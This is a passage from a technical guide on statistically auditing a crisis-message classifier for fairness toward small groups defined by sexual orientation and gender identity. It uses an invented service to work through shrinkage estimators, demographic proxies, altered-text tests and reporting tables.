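*Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) estimates recall from the classifier's scores. Recall normally treats a dangerous message that scored just below the threshold the same as one that scored near zero, though the higher score suggests that the classifier almost detected the danger. The method fits a statistical model of the scores that positives and negatives receive, given a person's demographics and other recorded data. It then estimates recall as the share of the modelled scores for positives that lies above the threshold.

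A model that is too simple can be less accurate than the raw estimates. In simulations where race and age affected the scores jointly, a model without joint effects had much larger errors than the raw estimates. Miller and colleagues therefore test the model on data they did not use to fit it. If a simple description of one group's scores predicts this data better than the model does, they advise revising the model or using the raw estimate for that group.

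Structured regression, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, needs no scores. It treats each group's raw recall as a noisy measurement and fits a regression to all of them. The regression has a term for each characteristic, such as being under 18 or asexual, and one for each full combination of characteristics. It can also include averages, such as average message length. A penalty keeps a term at or near zero unless the data support it. The estimate for asexual teenagers would thus draw on data from other teenagers and other asexual users. With no penalty, the method returns the raw figures, and with a very large one it gives every group the same recall.

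*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also estimates a group's result from the effects of its separate characteristics. It sets the amount of shrinkage with a formula that estimates the error from the available data, so no data has to be set aside. It can also use results from other organisations that run the same model, and it needs only each organisation's group averages and counts. Several crisis services with the same classifier could pool results for asexual users this way, although a count as low as four out of six may be too small to share safely.

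### Adding predictions for unlabelled conversations

Prediction-powered inference uses cheap predictions for all of a group's conversations and corrects them with a few human labels. In the labelling example, the reviewers found one positive among 100 of the 400 low-scoring conversations, which gave an estimate of four. Suppose a language model reads all 400 and marks 16 as urgent, including three of the 100 that the reviewers read. A typical 100 would contain four marked conversations, so this sample probably had slightly too few urgent ones. The estimate should therefore rise:

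estimated positives = 4 + λ × (16 − 4 × 3)

Here λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If λ is 1, the estimate is eight, and if λ is 0, it stays at four. Kawano and colleagues set λ from the labelled data. With weak predictions, λ fell to about a third, which would give an estimate of 5.3 here. Keeping λ at 1 with equally weak predictions made the results less accurate than using no predictions.

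Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, then shrinks each group's corrected estimate towards a value predicted from facts about the group. An extension lets the estimates for closely related groups influence each other more. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) had already combined correction and shrinkage in a similar way.

Measuring the language model's errors on heterosexual users, who have plenty of labels, and applying the same correction to asexual users can give biased results. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) warn in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that this happens if the errors differ even mildly between groups. Their method learns from other groups how predictions relate to human labels, but takes the final correction from the labels of the group being measured.

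### How much accuracy the methods gain

In the table, James–Stein is an older shrinkage formula that pulls every group by the same proportion.

| Source | Test data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Simulated heart-risk scores; 96,229 hospital admissions | Raw figures | At least one model beat the raw figures in each of six simulations; the smallest groups gained most |
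| Herlihy and colleagues | Samples of 5,000 hospital admissions in 32 groups; 4,282 speech recordings | Raw figures, model-based metrics, James–Stein, empirical Bayes | Much lower error than raw figures, especially in groups of 25 or fewer; confidence intervals up to 20% narrower |
| Khodak and colleagues | Hospital, census and speech data | Raw figures, one average for all, James–Stein, structured regression | With data from other states or speech collections, error typically halved on census data and fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on speech |
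| Kawano and colleagues | A language model's accuracy on 34 types of task; chatbot ratings in 63 categories | Raw figures, predictions without smoothing, smoothing without predictions | Error fell from 8.2 to 6.1 points on the tasks (5.9 with the extension), and from 2.5 to 1.5 points on a 100-point rating scale |

The first two studies used the same hospital records but reached different conclusions about model-based metrics. Miller and colleagues found them often more accurate than raw figures, though their intervals were slightly too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues found them clearly less accurate than the other shrinkage methods, with intervals that missed the true value too often. Empirical Bayes did about as well as structured regression, so an auditor can get most of the gain in accuracy with just a spreadsheet. Structured regression, however, has an established way to calculate confidence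 intervals.

Shrinking each group's estimate towards a plain average helped much less in the tests by Kawano and colleagues, probably because a language model's accuracy varies so widely between types of task that the average is a poor guide to its accuracy on any one of them. How much shrinkage helps a crisis service depends on how similar its groups are, and that is hard to judge from the little data on small groups.

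### When shrinkage hides the worst-served group

Suppose the classifier had missed all six urgent conversations from asexual users. If its true recall for this group were 80%, that would happen in only about one in 16,000 samples of six, so the result would be strong evidence of a serious failure. Yet the same empirical Bayes calculation would give a smoothed recall of 61%.

Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. In the speech data, structured regression moved the estimated error rates for Black men, which were the highest, and white women, which were the lowest, towards the average. It moved them further when the analysis treated each speaker as one observation, because the groups were then smaller.

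This is a serious objection, because shrinkage reduces the average error across groups while an audit looks for exceptions. If six groups are typical and one is not, shrinkage can improve six estimates and worsen the seventh while still lowering the average error. The published tests do little to rule this out for the smallest groups, because researchers need plenty of data on a group to know its true performance. Khodak and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, and *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) dropped subgroups with fewer than four times as many observations as it sampled.

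One reply is to publish the raw and smoothed figures together, as a study of sepsis care in German hospitals did for death rates (*Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*). For asexual users, the audit would report that the classifier flagged four of six, with a raw recall of 66.7% (30.0% to 90.3%) and a smoothed recall of 77.9%. The empirical Bayes formula also gives an interval of 70% to 86% for the smoothed figure. Most of that interval's apparent precision comes from assuming that asexual users are a typical group, so the auditor should not use it to show that a gap lies within the equivalence margin.

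Another reply is to pull each group's estimate towards a prediction based on that group's characteristics. Suppose half of the urgent conversations from asexual users are short, and the classifier's recall is 90% on long conversations and 40% on short ones. The predicted recall is then 65%, and the smoothed estimate would be close to 65% instead of 78%. In benchmark tests by Kawano and colleagues, such predictors generally improved estimates the most. But they help only if they capture the reason for the low recall. Conversation length would not account for errors caused by a community's slang, and seven groups are too few to support more than one or two predictors.

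Auditors can also check the smoothed figures against held-back labels. Kawano and colleagues divided the labelled sample into five parts, fitted each method without one part and compared its estimates with the raw figures from that part. Those raw figures are noisy too, so a simple comparison made the chosen method's error look four times as large as it was. After a correction, the reported error was within about 7% of the true one. However, their categories had about 108 labels each on average. The six positives among asexual users would leave about one in each part, so a good overall result would be almost no evidence that the estimate for that group is accurate.

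A more direct check uses a larger group known to have low recall. The classifier flagged 68 of 100 positives from "unsure" users, the only group with a demonstrated gap. Suppose the auditor keeps only six of these, four of them flagged, and repeats the whole empirical Bayes calculation. Smoothed recall for "unsure" users becomes 81%, slightly higher than the raw figure for heterosexual users, so the gap disappears. At this service, a smoothed recall based on six positives is therefore no evidence that the classifier works well for the group.

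## Inferring missing attributes and testing altered texts

The invented service's test set has only six positives from asexual respondents, but it also has 85,000 conversations, 8,500 of them urgent, from non-respondents, whose orientations are unknown. An auditor can try to estimate these orientations with a proxy, which is a guess at a person's group from other data, such as a name or the text itself. The auditor can also alter texts and check whether the classifier's output changes, which doesn't require knowing users' orientations.

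### Weighting by estimated probabilities

To build a proxy, the auditor trains a second model on conversations from respondents, whose orientation is known. The model then gives each non-respondent a probability p of belonging to the subgroup. A threshold estimator counts everyone above, say, 50% as a member and ignores everyone else. A weighted estimator counts each person as a fraction of a member:

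recall in g = Σ (p × flagged) / Σ p, summed over the positives

Suppose four non-respondents sent urgent messages:

| User | Probability of being bisexual | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | No |
| C | 0.4 | Yes |
| D | 0.1 | Yes |

The threshold estimator keeps A and B and gives a recall of 50%. The weighted estimator gives (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 2.0 = 70%. For a rare group, the threshold may exclude everyone, because few users will reach the 50% cutoff.

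*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work arguing that the threshold estimator tends to exaggerate gaps. Weighting reduces this problem if the probabilities are well calibrated. But calibration is not enough to reveal a gap. If 5% of users are bisexual and the model gives everyone a 5% probability of being bisexual, it is perfectly calibrated, yet the weighted recall for bisexual users equals the recall for all users.

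### When the weighted estimate is wrong

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) identifies the sources of error in a weighted estimate. For recall, the error depends on the average error of the probabilities among the positives that the classifier flagged and among those that it missed.

Among the invented service's non-respondents, the classifier flagged 6,300 urgent conversations and missed 2,200. Suppose the estimated probabilities of being bisexual add up to 400 for the flagged conversations and 100 for the missed ones, so the weighted recall is 400/500, or 80%. If 170 of the missed conversations are actually from bisexual users, true recall is 400/570, or 70%. The probabilities for the missed conversations were too low by an average of only three percentage points (70/2,200), but this raised the recall estimate by ten points. Such an error is plausible because a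 short message gives both models little information.

The auditor cannot measure these average errors without knowing people's groups, but can assume a range for them. If each average error is at most one percentage point in either direction, the true number of flagged conversations from bisexual users is between 337 and 463 and the number of missed ones is between 78 and 122, which puts recall between 73% and 86%. Under the same assumption, recall for asexual users, who may account for about 34 of the 8,500 positives, could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

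Wastvedt and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error, which for recall is:

error ≤ (1 + estimated miss rate) × |1 − estimated positives in the group / true positives in the group|

In the example, the limit is 1.2 × |1 − 500/570|, or 15 points, compared with an actual error of ten points. The limit holds if, for instance, the probabilities are too low in both sets or too high in both. It is too loose to be useful for precision. It also requires an outside figure for the group's true number of positives. Medical researchers can often get this from published disease rates, but nobody publishes how many bisexual people text a crisis service.

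In their simulations, more data reduced sampling error but not this bias. Sampling error was still the larger problem in most settings they tried, and they expect it to outweigh the bias for small groups.

### Why the most accurate proxy may not be the best

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, study proxies that give each person a definite label. They first assume that, among the positives in each group, the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Their formula can then be rearranged as:

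estimated gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

Here a is the share of people labelled as members who really are members, and b is the share of people labelled as non-members who really are non-members. Mislabelling makes the two labelled groups more alike, so the estimated gap is too small.

The formula has an odd consequence. Suppose two groups have 500 positives each and the proxy mislabels 200 people in total:

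| | Errors split evenly | All errors in group A |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A labelled B | 100 | 200 |
| Members of B labelled A | 100 | 0 |
| People labelled A who belong to A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| People labelled B who belong to B | 400 of 500 (80%) | 500 of 700 (71%) |
| Size at which a 20-point gap appears | 12.0 points | 14.3 points |

Both proxies make the same number of errors, but the one whose errors are more concentrated in one group gives the better estimate. Awasthi and colleagues prove that when two groups are the same size, the estimate is always best if all the errors fall in one group.

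For a rare group, the main danger is wrongly labelling outsiders as members. Suppose a proxy recognises 80% of the 34 asexual users with urgent messages and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else. It labels about 27 asexual users and 423 others as asexual, so a, the share of labelled users who are asexual, is 6%. A true gap of 30 points would appear as less than two points. A rule that labels only people who write "I'm asexual" would miss most of the group but wrongly label few others, so by the formula it would barely shrink the measured gap.

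That rule probably violates the assumption, though, because people who state their orientation may also state their distress more openly. Awasthi and colleagues show what can happen when the assumption fails by comparing seven proxies for gender on American census data, using a classifier that predicts high incomes. The true gap in recall was 11.5 points. The least accurate proxy (82.7%) came closest, with an estimate of 12.0 points, while a more accurate one (83.8%) gave 20.5. Both estimates were too large, which the formula rules out when the assumption holds, and a separate test confirmed that it had failed.

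If the assumption holds, the auditor can correct the estimate by dividing it by (a + b − 1), with a and b measured on a small sample of people whose group is known. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on professional footballers, using names to guess nationality and a separate model to predict high wages from age and skill. With 250 players of known nationality, the correction reduced the average error in the estimated gap from 8.3 to 4.6 points. On the census data, the uncorrected estimate was closer to the true gap.

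### What could serve as a proxy

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding is a well-tested way to infer race and ethnicity in the United States. It combines census data on surnames with the ethnic make-up of a person's neighbourhood. On AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, Wastvedt and colleagues cite scores of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups, 0.77 for multiracial people and only 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

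They used these probabilities to audit a model for osteoporosis. They argued that errors in the probabilities should be unrelated to the model's errors, because having an unusual surname for one's ethnic group has no bearing on whether the model is wrong about one's osteoporosis. Under that assumption, some differences in false-positive rates between ethnic groups remained even when they allowed for large errors in the probabilities. When they instead assumed perfectly correlated errors and a 20% error in each group's size, the ranges of false-positive rates for all four groups overlapped.

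*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that putting guessed race into a regression as a category mixes the effects of different groups, and recommends treating such audits as a diagnostic tool. An anonymous text line has a more basic problem, since it has no surnames or addresses from which to guess race.

Surname lists don't reveal sexual orientation or gender identity, so auditors have to rely on the text, where some users state their identity outright. *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* (2025) collects such statements from online posts and finds that 5–8% of people who disclose a gender describe themselves as transgender and 1–2% as non-binary. It advises treating people who say nothing as missing data. Counting them as non-members would be wrong, because most members of a group have no reason to mention their identity.

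Guessing sexual orientation from the rest of a conversation works poorly. In *DeepHelp*, a master's thesis on the Shout data, Cahn (2021) trained a model to predict whether a texter was heterosexual, and it was right 61.0% of the time. Always answering "heterosexual" would have been right more often if the test data had the same mix as the survey, where 65.5% of respondents were heterosexual. Larger models did little better, which Cahn takes as a sign that the conversations do not contain the answer.

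Newer language models can infer gender from long histories, but they rely partly on stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their demographics, then asked a language model to infer those demographics from the remaining messages. It reached an F1 of 0.76 for gender but misclassified half of the women as men, largely because it treated technical topics as male. An audit based on these guesses would compare women who write as the model expects women to write with a group of men and the remaining women. The data recorded only men and women, so the study did not test how well the model identifies non-binary people.

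### Whether an auditor should guess at all

Using a proxy to infer the orientation of someone who declined to state it overrides their choice. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) argues that a correct inference can itself violate a person's privacy, even if the model never saw that person's data in training. Awasthi and colleagues warn that misgendering, one kind of incorrect inference, can seriously hurt people. They also warn that a model built only for an internal audit may later be used for other purposes. If a crisis service's list of teenagers labeled as probably gay leaked, it could endanger them whether or not the labels were correct.

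The usual reply is that the audit needs no such list. Fabris and colleagues use quantification, a family of methods that estimate how common a group is in a set of people without deciding who belongs to it. For recall, the auditor would estimate the subgroup's share of the flagged positives and of the missed ones:

recall in g = (share of flagged × 6,300) / (share of flagged × 6,300 + share of missed × 2,200)

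Two of their methods estimated gaps between groups precisely but classified individuals poorly. Their experiments measured gaps in how often a classifier accepts people, not in recall. Such methods address the fear of leaks well but the problem of consent only partly, because the model still processes the messages of people who refused to answer.

Consent is a problem even for public posts. *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (2020) acknowledges that many users do not know how researchers use what they write, but concludes that benefits such as better public-health research justify the risks. That argument is weaker for private messages sent in a crisis. A service could at least leave out everyone who chose "prefer not to say" and apply the proxy only to users who never saw the survey, provided it had told them about such research.

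The hardest objection to answer is that some attributes are self-defined. If being non-binary means identifying as non-binary, a model can only find people who write like those who said they were. Fabris and colleagues accept that self-reported labels are preferable and that fixed categories can erase people who do not fit them. Awasthi and colleagues reply that preliminary evidence of a gap can win the resources for a more careful evaluation. This supports using a proxy to decide whether to run a better survey, but not to declare that the classifier works equally well for everyone.

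### The Shout estimates

Liu and colleagues inferred that non-binary texters were over-represented in Shout's survey, because 4.94% of respondents were non-binary but a model reading the conversations marked only 1.60% of all texters as non-binary. (According to their methods section, the label also covers trans men and trans women.)

A model that misses many members would also produce a low count. The true share follows from the marked share once the model's error rates are known:

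true share = (marked share − false-positive rate) / (model's recall − false-positive rate)

Liu and colleagues do not report these two rates. They report a "weighted accuracy" of 95.92%, and the conclusion depends on what that means:

| | Plain accuracy | Average of the accuracies for members and non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Score for always answering "no" | 95.06% | 50% |
| A model that fits the published figures | Finds 25% of members, wrongly marks 0.4% of others | Finds about 92% of members or more |
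| True share of non-binary texters | Anything from 0% to about 9% | At most about 1.7% |

If the reported figure is plain accuracy, the model barely beats one that never marks anyone. With a recall of 25% and a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the formula gives a true share of (1.60 − 0.4) / (25 − 0.4), or 4.9%, so the survey could be perfectly representative. If the reported figure is accuracy averaged over the two classes, the over-representation is real, as long as the model works as well on non-respondents as on respondents.

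The paper defines weighted accuracy as the average over classes, which favours its conclusion, but its figures elsewhere do not follow that definition. Its model for sorting messages into six conversation stages has stage accuracies that average 89.1%, yet the paper reports an overall figure of 87.75%. Both readings of the term would give the same score on a validation set with equal numbers of members and non-members, but the paper says only that the classes were imbalanced and gives no counts. The 1.60% is therefore weak evidence about who answers the survey. If the model also marked only about 1.6% of respondents, the low count would come from the model.

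Cahn, working with the same data, corrects for the model's errors. The correction first sets the model's cut-off so that it marks the right share of respondents. It then assumes that an imperfect model's count for any other group of texters is pulled towards the survey's figure:

predicted share = m × true share + (1 − m) × survey share

Here m is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose 80% of respondents are women, the model predicts that 78% of another set of texters are women, and m is 0.4. The true share of women in that set is then (78 − 0.6 × 80) / 0.4, or 75%.

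| Group | Share in the survey | Corrected share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Women and girls | 80.3% | 73.6–74.8% |
| Under 18 | 33.9% | 28.9–29.5% |
| White | 89.4% | 80.7–83.1% |
| Asian | 3.9% | 4.6–6.4% |

Cahn also finds that the survey over-represents gay, lesbian, bisexual and pansexual texters and under-represents heterosexual and deaf texters. Because the corrections go in both directions, models that miss group members cannot explain all of them. The thesis is therefore better evidence of survey bias than the published paper.

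The ranges are still too narrow because, as Cahn notes, they leave out any error in the correction, which assumes that m is the same for non-respondents as for respondents. For white texters m was only 0.17, so the correction turns a one-point difference in the predictions into one of almost six points.

### Reading identity from the text under test

Even a proxy that counted a group correctly could mislead an audit of recall, because the proxy and the crisis classifier read the same words. Suppose trans users sent 200 urgent messages:

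| Message | Positives | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being trans | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Does not | 140 | 84 | 60% |
| All | 200 | 138 | 69% |

A text-based proxy would mostly find the 60 users who mention being trans, so the auditor would report a recall near 90%. The users the proxy misses are disproportionately those the classifier also fails, because they write briefly or indirectly.

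Awasthi and colleagues construct a case in which a classifier has no gap, but the gap estimated with the most accurate possible proxy for group membership is 100 points. The proxy and the classifier rely on the same feature, so everyone the proxy labels as a group member gets the same decision.

An auditor can avoid this circularity by comparing kinds of language directly instead of making claims about identity. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that dialect may be the most important feature in an audit of a toxicity classifier. A crisis service could likewise compare recall for messages with and without a community's slang. This comparison can use all 10,000 positives in the invented service's test set and doesn't require guessing anyone's demographics. It would show whether the classifier misses a larger share of messages containing that slang, but not how much this harms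 the community, because many members may never use it.

### Changing the text and watching the output

Altered-text tests need no demographic data. They draw on counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person stay the same if the person belonged to a different group and everything else were equal. In the simplest version, the auditor takes urgent messages that mention no identity, adds "I'm asexual." to one copy of each and "I'm straight." to another, and runs both copies through the classifier.

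Each message is compared with its own altered version, so small effects are easy to detect. Suppose the auditor changes "straight" to "asexual" in 500 messages, and 12 lose their flag while two gain one. Recall has fallen by two points. If the wording made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only 1.3% of the time. To detect a two-point gap between real groups with 80% power, the auditor would need about 6,500 positives in each group.

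Adding any sentence can change the output, so the auditor also needs a neutral control, such as "I'm a teacher." The auditor should vary the sentence's wording and position. Comparing the classifier's scores as well as its flags shows whether an identity word moves messages closer to the threshold even when they don't cross it. For a model like Cerebral's, which adds up weights for words and phrases, the auditor can read the effect from the weights without running any messages.

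If adding an identity word changes the classifier's output, the change is not always a fault. At Crisis Text Line, trans texters had suicidal thoughts more often than others, so a classifier that raises its score after "I'm trans" may be reflecting that difference. A lower score for an urgent message is harder to justify. The auditor should also run the test on non-urgent messages to see whether an identity word causes false alarms.

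### Identity statements in messages of distress

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAlssionate Other*, applied this kind of test to language models that reply to people in distress. They took 1,154 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 153 about loneliness, and excluded any that already mentioned an identity. They then made 16 versions of each post, 15 of which began with an added sentence. Nine of these sentences named a marginalised identity, such as "I'm trans" or "I'm an immigrant", four named a majority identity, and two said that the writer was a student or a teacher. Six models replied to every version.

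The identity made little difference to how safely the models responded. The weakest model recognised the suicide risk about 50% of the time, and the best 96–98% of the time. But within each model, the average rates of recognising risk and of pointing to crisis services each differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. These results would matter most to a crisis service, since recognising risk in a reply is close to flagging a message.

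The models did differ in how they explained the distress. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed it to the writer's identity, without support in the post, in 4.6% of replies to marginalised writers in one dataset and 8.7% in the other, compared with 0.5% and 0.3% for majority identities. The rates were highest for immigrants, at 14% and 34%. In one case, "financial worries" in the reply became "your immigration status" once the writer claimed to be an immigrant. Yet immigrants were among the least likely to be referred to a service for immigrants.

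Another language model scored most of the replies. One of the researchers checked 50 of its judgments on blame and agreed with 49, a reassuring result from a small sample. When the researchers gave the models instructions written with a clinician, unsupported blame fell below 1% on average in both datasets.

The choice of output matters because a test that recorded only whether the models recognised risk would have found almost nothing. Averages over nine identities can also hide a problem with one of them. The study did not include asexual or non-binary writers.

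### What altered texts miss

Adding "I'm trans" to a stranger's post leaves the original author's slang, topics, length and degree of openness in place, so it does not produce a post that a trans person would write. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover identities that people convey implicitly or combine with other identities.

This limitation is serious because differences in writing are probably the main reason a text classifier fails a group. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, SpanEmo wrongly detected anger far more often in tweets with many features of African American English. Adding "I'm Black" to tweets in standard English would not have revealed that. Passing an altered-text test rules out only one cause of a performance gap, sensitivity to identity words, so a classifier that passes could still miss half of a community's urgent messages.

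Rewriting whole messages in a group's style would be a stronger test. A language model could do this quickly and cheaply, but it might reproduce stereotypes like those that Zaman and Garimella found. Members of the community would do it better. If the service has already recruited participants, it can replace the standard phrases for suicidal thoughts in real messages with the participants' own. To learn how much missing a phrase lowers recall, the auditor still needs to know how often real users write it.

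## Reporting the result, with published audits as examples

Most people who rely on an audit see only its report. If the report gives only a recall of 66.7%, they cannot tell whether the classifier caught 4 urgent conversations out of 6 or 400 out of 600. With the counts, they can calculate the confidence interval and redo the comparison themselves.

### The results table

The report should begin with how many users answered. In the invented service, 15% of users disclosed their sexual orientation. Suppose that 12,000 of the other 85,000 users chose "prefer not to say", 31,000 skipped the question and 42,000 left before seeing it. The report can give only the overall disclosure rate, because the rate for each group is unknown.

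The counts come next. The counts of people and some of the counts of flagged texts are new, and the rest come from earlier steps of the audit.

| Group | Conversations | Positives | People who wrote the positives | Flagged texts | Flagged positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 9,000 | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 720 |
| Gay or lesbian | 3,000 | 300 | 110 | 420 | 252 |
| Bisexual | 1,000 | 100 | 62 | 130 | 80 |
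| Unsure | 1,000 | 100 | 71 | 120 | 68 |
| Pansexual | 540 | 54 | 31 | 75 | 46 |
| Queer | 300 | 30 | 22 | 36 | 21 |
| Asexual | 60 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Other written answers | 100 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| All respondents | 15,000 | 1,500 | 608 | 2,002 | 1,200 |
| Non-respondents | 85,000 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 10,500 | 6,300 |

The scores below have 95% intervals in brackets. The minimum detectable gap is for recall, compared with heterosexual users. The verdicts are also for recall and use the ten-point margin that the service set in advance.

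| Group | Recall | Precision | F1 | Minimum detectable gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | 80.0% (77.3–82.5) | 60.0% (57.2–62.7) | 68.6% (66.3–70.8) | – | Reference group |
| Gay or lesbian | 84.0% (79.4–87.7) | 60.0% (55.2–64.6) | 70.0% (66.1–73.7) | 8 points | Within margin |
| Bisexual | 80.0% (71.1–86.7) | 61.5% (53.0–69.5) | 69.6% (62.4–75.9) | 14 points | Within margin |
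| Unsure | 68.0% (58.3–76.3) | 56.7% (47.7–65.2) | 61.8% (54.1–69.0) | 14 points | Gap shown |
| Pansexual | 85.2% (73.4–92.3) | 61.3% (50.0–71.5) | 71.3% (61.8–79.3) | 19 points | Unresolved |
| Queer | 70.0% (52.1–83.3) | 58.3% (42.2–72.9) | 63.6% (49.6–75.7) | 26 points | Unresolved |
| Asexual | 66.7% (30.0–90.3) | 57.1% (25.0–84.2) | 61.5% (31.8–84.6) | 52 points | Unresolved |

The second table leaves out users who gave write-in answers, because a single recall figure covering several unrelated identities would not describe any of them. The first table includes these users so that the rows add up and readers can see that no group was left out.

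The intervals assume that every conversation is independent. Allowing for people who wrote several times (with ρ = 0.1) widens the intervals but doesn't change any of the verdicts.

The gap for "unsure" users is 12 points, which is smaller than the minimum detectable gap of 14 points for their group. The two figures are consistent because the audit still had about a 70% chance of detecting a true gap of 12 points.

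The most important caveat belongs directly beside the tables: the verdicts apply only to respondents, and recall was lower among non-respondents (74.1%).

A summary for users could read: "Among people who told us their orientation, the classifier missed 32 of 100 urgent conversations from those who answered 'unsure' and 180 of 900 from heterosexual people. We have too few urgent conversations from asexual people to know whether it works as well for them. It could work much worse for them, and this audit might not have detected that."

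A public version may have to hide counts below ten to protect privacy. It would then also have to omit the exact interval and minimum detectable gap for asexual users, because a reader could use either one to calculate that there were six positives. It could instead give the minimum detectable gap as "more than 40 points", which is vague enough to protect these users and still shows that the audit could detect only very large gaps.

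### What to do about an unresolved group

An unresolved group should stay in the table and the summary every year until the service has an answer. If the report leaves out asexual users, readers may assume that the classifier works for them, and the service loses a reason to collect more data.

Meanwhile, staff can read the two urgent conversations from asexual users that the classifier missed. Two cases are too few to estimate recall, but they can suggest a cause that the service can test on everyone. Suppose both users described suicidal thoughts with the same phrase, which the classifier does not recognise. The service searches all 10,000 positives for that phrase, leaving out the original two because it already knew that the classifier had missed them. It finds the phrase in 43 others, of which the classifier flagged 20. Recall for those messages is 47%, with an interval of 33% to 61%,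 compared with 75% for all positives. This is good evidence of a fault that the service can fix, and the test did not require knowing anyone's orientation.

Complaints can reveal misses that the reviewers also overlooked, so each complaint about a missed message is worth a case review. Auditors cannot calculate a rate from complaints, since nobody knows how many people had the same experience and did not complain. A person who gave up waiting in a crisis may never write again, so an absence of complaints is very weak evidence that the classifier works.

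The service can also reduce harm before it knows whether the classifier performs worse for some groups. For example, it could limit how long unflagged messages wait, which would protect people in every group whose urgent messages the classifier misses.

The report should set a date for re-testing and state how large a gap the new test could detect. For example, the service could commit to labelling its stored conversations from asexual respondents within six months and then repeating the comparison with about 60 positives, enough to detect a gap of about 18 points. It should test on the planned date, not whenever the figures look interesting, because testing growing data repeatedly at the 5% level raises the chance of a false finding to about 8% with two tests and about 14% with five.

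### Published scores that depend on a few people

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict whether a patient will attempt suicide within 90 days of an outpatient visit. The models used structured medical records, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, instead of text. The data covered 755,322 visits to one Massachusetts health system, and an attempt followed 1,141 of them. For Black patients, precision and recall were zero in some cases, which the researchers call "unfair treatment".

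The reported counts do not support that conclusion for primary care. The primary-care test set included 3,698 visits by Black patients but only one Black patient with a suicide attempt, so recall for that group could only be 0% or 100%. The model that did best on primary-care patients caught 44% of attempts overall, so even if it worked equally well for all groups, it would probably miss that one attempt.

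The researchers also applied the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice that treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' rates as a warning sign. The model was almost bound to fail because there was only one attempt among Black patients. Their recall could only be 0%, which made the ratio zero, or 100%, which was more than twice the overall recall of 44%.

The mental-health test set had 12 Black patients with an attempt, which is still few, but enough to reveal a severe failure. The weaker of the two mental-health models in the fairness analysis had an overall recall of 57%. If its recall for Black patients were the same, it would miss all 12 about four times in 100,000. A recall of zero for Black patients would therefore be strong evidence of a problem in the mental-health set, but almost no evidence in the primary-care set. A report that mentions zeros "in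 some cases" should give the number of patients with an attempt beside each zero.

In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026) use a language-model pipeline to record 13 symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, from the clinical notes of patients with an implant that stimulates a nerve in the neck. They call their analysis of race and gender exploratory and warn that it cannot support strong conclusions about fairness. One of their comparison datasets had one Asian and two Black participants.

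That label is right, but some of the figures beside it are less certain than they look. The largest model's precision was 95% for both men and women, with intervals of roughly 92% to 97%. Thakkar and colleagues calculated these intervals by resampling notes instead of patients, which they acknowledge may make them too narrow. The main test set had 362 notes from 23 patients. If notes about the same patient are even slightly correlated (ρ = 0.1), they give as much information as about 146 independent notes, and the intervals should be more than 50% wider. Thakkar and colleagues also contrast a smaller model's F1 of 83% for Asian patients with 89% for Black patients. The 23 patients were drawn from data that were 4% Asian, so the figure for Asian patients may be based on one person.

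When an audit reports its error counts, readers can check a claim that the classifier performs similarly across groups. In *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data in Remote Parkinson Disease*, Islam, Park and colleagues (2026) present software they built to rate the quality of recordings people make at home for a Parkinson's assessment. They describe its performance for men and women as comparable. For speech recordings, it made 7 errors in 44 for men and 13 in 57 for women. An interval calculated from those counts runs from an error rate 9 percentage points lower for women to one 22 points higher, so the data do not rule out a large gap. Islam and colleagues call their subgroup results preliminary.

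More than 20% of participants did not disclose their race, and the researchers pooled all non-White participants because each group was small. The error rate for speech recordings differed significantly for the pooled group, but readers can't tell from this whether the software fails Black participants, Asian participants or both.

### An early study that inferred its demographics

In 2021, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* compared how well classifiers detected depression across groups of Twitter users. Neither of its two datasets recorded users' race, and gender was an estimate from an older model. The researchers therefore inferred race and gender from the words in users' tweets, using models that were about 82% accurate for race and 83% for gender. They kept only users whose predictions had a confidence above 95%.

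This creates the circularity that arises whenever a proxy and a classifier use the same text. To try to reduce it, the researchers split each person's tweets in two and inferred demographics from one half and depression from the other. They also identified some users and inferred their demographics from their names. All three approaches gave similar depression results. These checks make it less likely that the findings depend on one proxy, but a person writes in a similar style in both halves, and the labels still allowed only two genders.

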